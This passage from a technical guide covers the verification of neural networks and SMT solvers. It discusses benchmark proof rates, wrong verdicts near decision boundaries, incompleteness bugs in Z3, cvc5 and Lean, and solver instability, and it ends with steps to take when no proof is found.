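In **Paired-Bias**, two channels of a convolutional network compute the same number s and then add different constants, b and c, where b is larger. ReLU never decreases, so ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct label's score is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences, and the other labels score 0. The small network from the first section, h(s) = 0.5 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), has this form. Interval arithmetic fails on the larger networks for the same reason it fails on the small one.

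The team ran five leading verifiers on 225 problems, with 600 seconds for each. The next table shows how many properties each tool proved.

| Tool | Constant-on-Box (5) | MEAP (14) | Paired-Bias (46) | All nine kinds (225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 5 | 13 | 36 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 6 | 35 | 188 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 14 | 36 | 160 |
| Marabou | 5 | 2 | 34 | 122 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 31 | 102 |

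The remaining problems had different outcomes:

| Tool | Wrongly falsified | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Nnenum scored zero on Constant-on-Box and MEAP because they use operations it does not support, so these scores are not evidence of how strong its bounds are. Marabou proved 54% of all the problems but 73% of those it could process. The 73% figure is the better guide for a user whose network contains only supported layers.

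The proof rate also depends heavily on the kind of network. Marabou proved all 50 problems of one easy convolutional kind but only two of the 14 MEAP problems. For a network like the MEAP ones, with the same 20% prior, a missing proof from Marabou would raise the chance that the property is false only to 23%, while one from α,β-CROWN would raise it to 78%. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 14 problems.

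True properties also become harder to prove as they come closer to being false. One test with polynomial networks varied the gap between the box and a known point where the label changes. With a 300-second limit, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties when the gap was 0.005, four when it was 0.001, and one when it was 0.0001. So a missing proof can be a sign of a small margin even when the property is true.

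### Wrong answers near the boundary

Eight verdicts in the table were false reports of a violation. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these mainly to numerical tolerances. For one kind of network, they set the box size to, for example, 99.9% of the exact distance at which the label first changes. The property is therefore true, but some tools accepted an input that only nearly violated it. The same thing happened in VNN-COMP when the organisers allowed a tolerance for counterexamples.

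Some of the known answers are less certain than the paper suggests. It describes all 225 properties as having analytic proofs, but for the 22 polynomial networks the team checked robustness with a numerical search from 50 random starting points in each box, which could miss a violation. The exact distances come from a mixed-integer program, and solvers for such programs usually round too.

The team also tested properties that were false by a small margin, and so found the bug with "or" mentioned in the section on known answers. Suppose a violation can take any of three forms, and the solver finds that the first can occur and the other two cannot. The correct verdict is "falsified", but the verifier reported "verified", apparently because it returned the result for whichever form it checked last. It would presumably have done the same if the first form had been left unresolved. After the fix,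 the verifier reports "verified" only when it has ruled out every form.

### Finding out why a verifier timed out

VeriStress-GT also includes measurements that help explain a timeout. They don't depend on the verifier, so anyone can calculate them for their own network. The most useful one for spotting coarse bounds is the *relative gap*, which is the difference between the lowest margin found by sampling and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the absolute value of the sampled margin. For the small network, the lowest value is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5, so the relative gap is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5, or 2.

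On the last 16 problems of MNIST_FC, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the gap was at least 200,000, far larger than on the other problems. This suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle on those 16, and that a tool with tighter bounds would help more than extra time.

Another measurement estimates how many inputs the margin depends on. In oval21, a benchmark of image classifiers, this estimate exceeded 1,000 on seven problems that at most two of the five verifiers could prove. Splitting the range of one input at a time makes little progress on such problems. These explanations rest on correlations in a few benchmarks, so they can guide what to try next but don't establish the cause.

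### Incompleteness bugs

SMT solvers answer "unknown" when they can't decide a formula. This is often legitimate, because solvers accept formulas from logics that no program can fully decide. An *incompleteness bug* occurs when a solver answers "unknown" to a formula it should be able to decide. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), the paper on the fuzzer STORM, treats "unknown" as a bug whenever the formula belongs to a decidable class.

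*Finding and Understanding Incompleteness Bugs in SMT Solvers* (Bringolf, Winterer and Su, 2022) reports a broader search for such bugs. In one case, Z3 was asked whether there is a whole number x whose square equals every whole number. There isn't, and trying a single value that is not a square would prove it. But Z3 returned "unknown", even when the researchers let the relevant procedure run for a million rounds, because the code never initialised a variable. Someone who saw only "unknown" might have concluded that the logic was too difficult for Z3.

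The team looked for two patterns:

- In a *regression incompleteness*, an older version of the solver decides the formula and the current one does not.
- In an *implication incompleteness*, the solver decides one formula but not a closely related one whose answer follows. For example, cvc5 found numbers s and k with s × k = 1, but returned "unknown" for s × k ≥ 1, which the same numbers satisfy.

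Their tool, Janus, generates such pairs automatically, starting from a formula with a known answer. If the formula has a solution, Janus weakens the formula, for instance by replacing "=" with "≥", so that the solution still works. If the formula has no solution, Janus strengthens it, so that there is still none. The new formula is usually easier, so an "unknown" from the solver is suspicious.

In three months, Janus ran 106 million tests on Z3 and cvc5, and about 760,000 returned "unknown". Most were duplicates. The team selected 31 cases to report, and the developers confirmed 26 and fixed 19. Of the confirmed bugs, 19 were regressions and seven were implication failures.

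The developers did not regard every surprising "unknown" as a fault. In one case, cvc5 solved a formula but returned "unknown" when the team replaced a part F with "false or F", which means the same. Cvc5 removed the "false", but this changed the order of the remaining parts and so the course of the search. The developers decided to accept this behaviour.

Later testing suggests that such solvers still have many bugs. *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration* (Winterer and Su, 2024) reports 102 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 84 of them confirmed by developers. That total includes both wrong answers and performance problems, so it can't be compared directly with the 26 from Janus.

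Proof checkers can also be incomplete. Lean's kernel rejects some correct statements about universe levels, which are Lean's labels for the sizes of types. A level may contain the expression imax(u, v), which is 0 if v is 0 and otherwise the larger of u and v. This expression always equals max(v, imax(u, v)), since both are 0 when v is 0 and the larger of u and v otherwise. Showing this requires treating the two cases separately, so a comparison that only simplifies each expression can miss such equalities. The user then gets a type error for a correct proof. This is inconvenient but safe, and writing the levels in another form may fix it.

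### Proofs that vanish after irrelevant edits

Renaming a variable doesn't change what a formula means, but it can change whether a solver finds a proof. Solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, and details such as names and order affect those choices. Researchers call this sensitivity *instability*.

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured this instability on 17,043 queries from six projects that had verified real software, such as a key-value store and a security hypervisor. For each query, the team's tool made 60 variants by shuffling the assumptions, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. The solver had 60 seconds for each variant. The team counted a query as unstable if statistical tests placed its success rate between 5% and 95%, or if the three kinds of change gave conflicting results.

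With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and in one project 5.0% were. The projects were finished, so their developers had probably already fixed the worst cases.

Upgrading the Z3 solver to a version released a year later made 285 stable queries unstable. The team traced 192 of them to two small changes, both of which affected the order in which Z3 stored the parts of an "or". Z3's developers had found the same two changes independently and have since fixed the problem.

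Two common remedies were of limited use. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds reduced the number of queries that never succeeded, but the unstable share stayed about the same. Changing only the random seed missed much of the instability. In the least stable project, 37% of the unstable queries were revealed only by shuffling the assumptions, and 4% only by changing the seed.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested 60,000 shuffled variants of queries with a limit of 20 minutes. Some queries came from a solver competition. Others came from *bounded model checking*, which looks for errors within a fixed number of steps, or from *symbolic execution*, which follows a program's paths using symbols in place of values. A query was "hard" if Z3, cvc5 or both had timed out on it. The table shows the share of unstable queries.

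| Source of the queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Solver competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |

Hard queries were less stable in five of the six comparisons. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from *Mariposa*, because Evans and colleagues also counted a query as unstable if all its variants succeeded but their running times varied widely. Some reordered queries took almost no time when the originals had taken nearly 16 minutes.

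Irrelevant assumptions seem to be a major cause of instability. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attributed 78% of the instability in existing query sets to such assumptions and built a tool that filters them out. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found a weaker effect in four projects written for the Rust verifier Verus. Giving the solver more background facts slightly increased instability in most of the projects but reduced it in one.

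In 2025, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues examined 11 troublesome Z3 queries by hand for *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*. They traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to users' mistaken expectations about how Z3 uses hints. One query returned either a proof or "unknown" depending on the random seed, until they changed one of Z3's 657 settings.

The Mariposa tool had classed three of the queries as unsolvable because they timed out in every variant it produced. After Cebeci and colleagues fixed the bugs, Z3 solved all three in less than a second. In one case, Z3 had derived a useful fact but failed to mark it as relevant, so its arithmetic solver never received it. The 11 queries were not a random sample, and each took several days of work to explain. But they show that a timeout in every variant doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

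All these measurements come from SMT solvers working on software. The rates for neural network verifiers may be quite different, although their searches also depend on choices such as which neuron to split next.

### What to do when no proof appears

1. **Run the positive controls.** Start with an easy one, such as a Constant-on-Box network with the same layer types. If the tool returns an error, it doesn't support something in the network, and the missing proof is no evidence about the property. Then run harder controls to estimate the proof rate.

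2. **Try to prove the negation.** In a theorem prover, give it "not P" in place of P. A proof settles the question even if it doesn't produce a specific counterexample. With a neural network verifier, choose a small region where the margin looks lowest and ask the tool to prove that h(x) ≤ 0 throughout it. Success means that every input in the region is a violation.

3. **Search for a counterexample.** Use an attack that is separate from the verifier, with many starting points, and replay anything it finds on the deployed system. Keep the lowest margin even if it is positive, because it will be useful in step 5.

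4. **Change the seed and the time limit.** Shuffle the assumptions and rename the symbols too, since reseeding alone misses many cases. If a tenth of the variants succeeded and their results were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one proof. One proof is enough, even if all the other attempts fail. It still needs the checks described in the earlier sections, because repeated attempts also give a soundness bug more chances to appear.

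5. **Weaken the property until a proof appears.** Shrink the input region, or require only h(x) > −0.1 instead of h(x) > 0. The strongest version that the tool can prove gives a lower limit on the true minimum, and the lowest margin from step 3 gives an upper limit. For the small network, interval arithmetic without splitting puts the minimum between −0.5 and 0.5. If the lower limit keeps rising as the tool splits the region further, more time will probably help. If the tool proves a property but fails on a weaker one, suspect an incompleteness bug.

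6. **Try a second tool.** Choose one that proves the controls, and estimate its rate separately. A failure by an unsuitable tool adds nothing. When Zhou and colleagues converted the queries from one Z3-based project for cvc5, it solved only about 14% of them, even after they had asked its developers for advice on the settings.

If none of this settles the question, the user can still rely on the weaker property from step 5. Suppose a tool proves ACAS Xu's property 3 for distances between 1,600 and 1,800 feet but not between 1,500 and 1,600. Engineers can use the network where the proof holds and fall back on the original lookup table for the remaining 100 feet.
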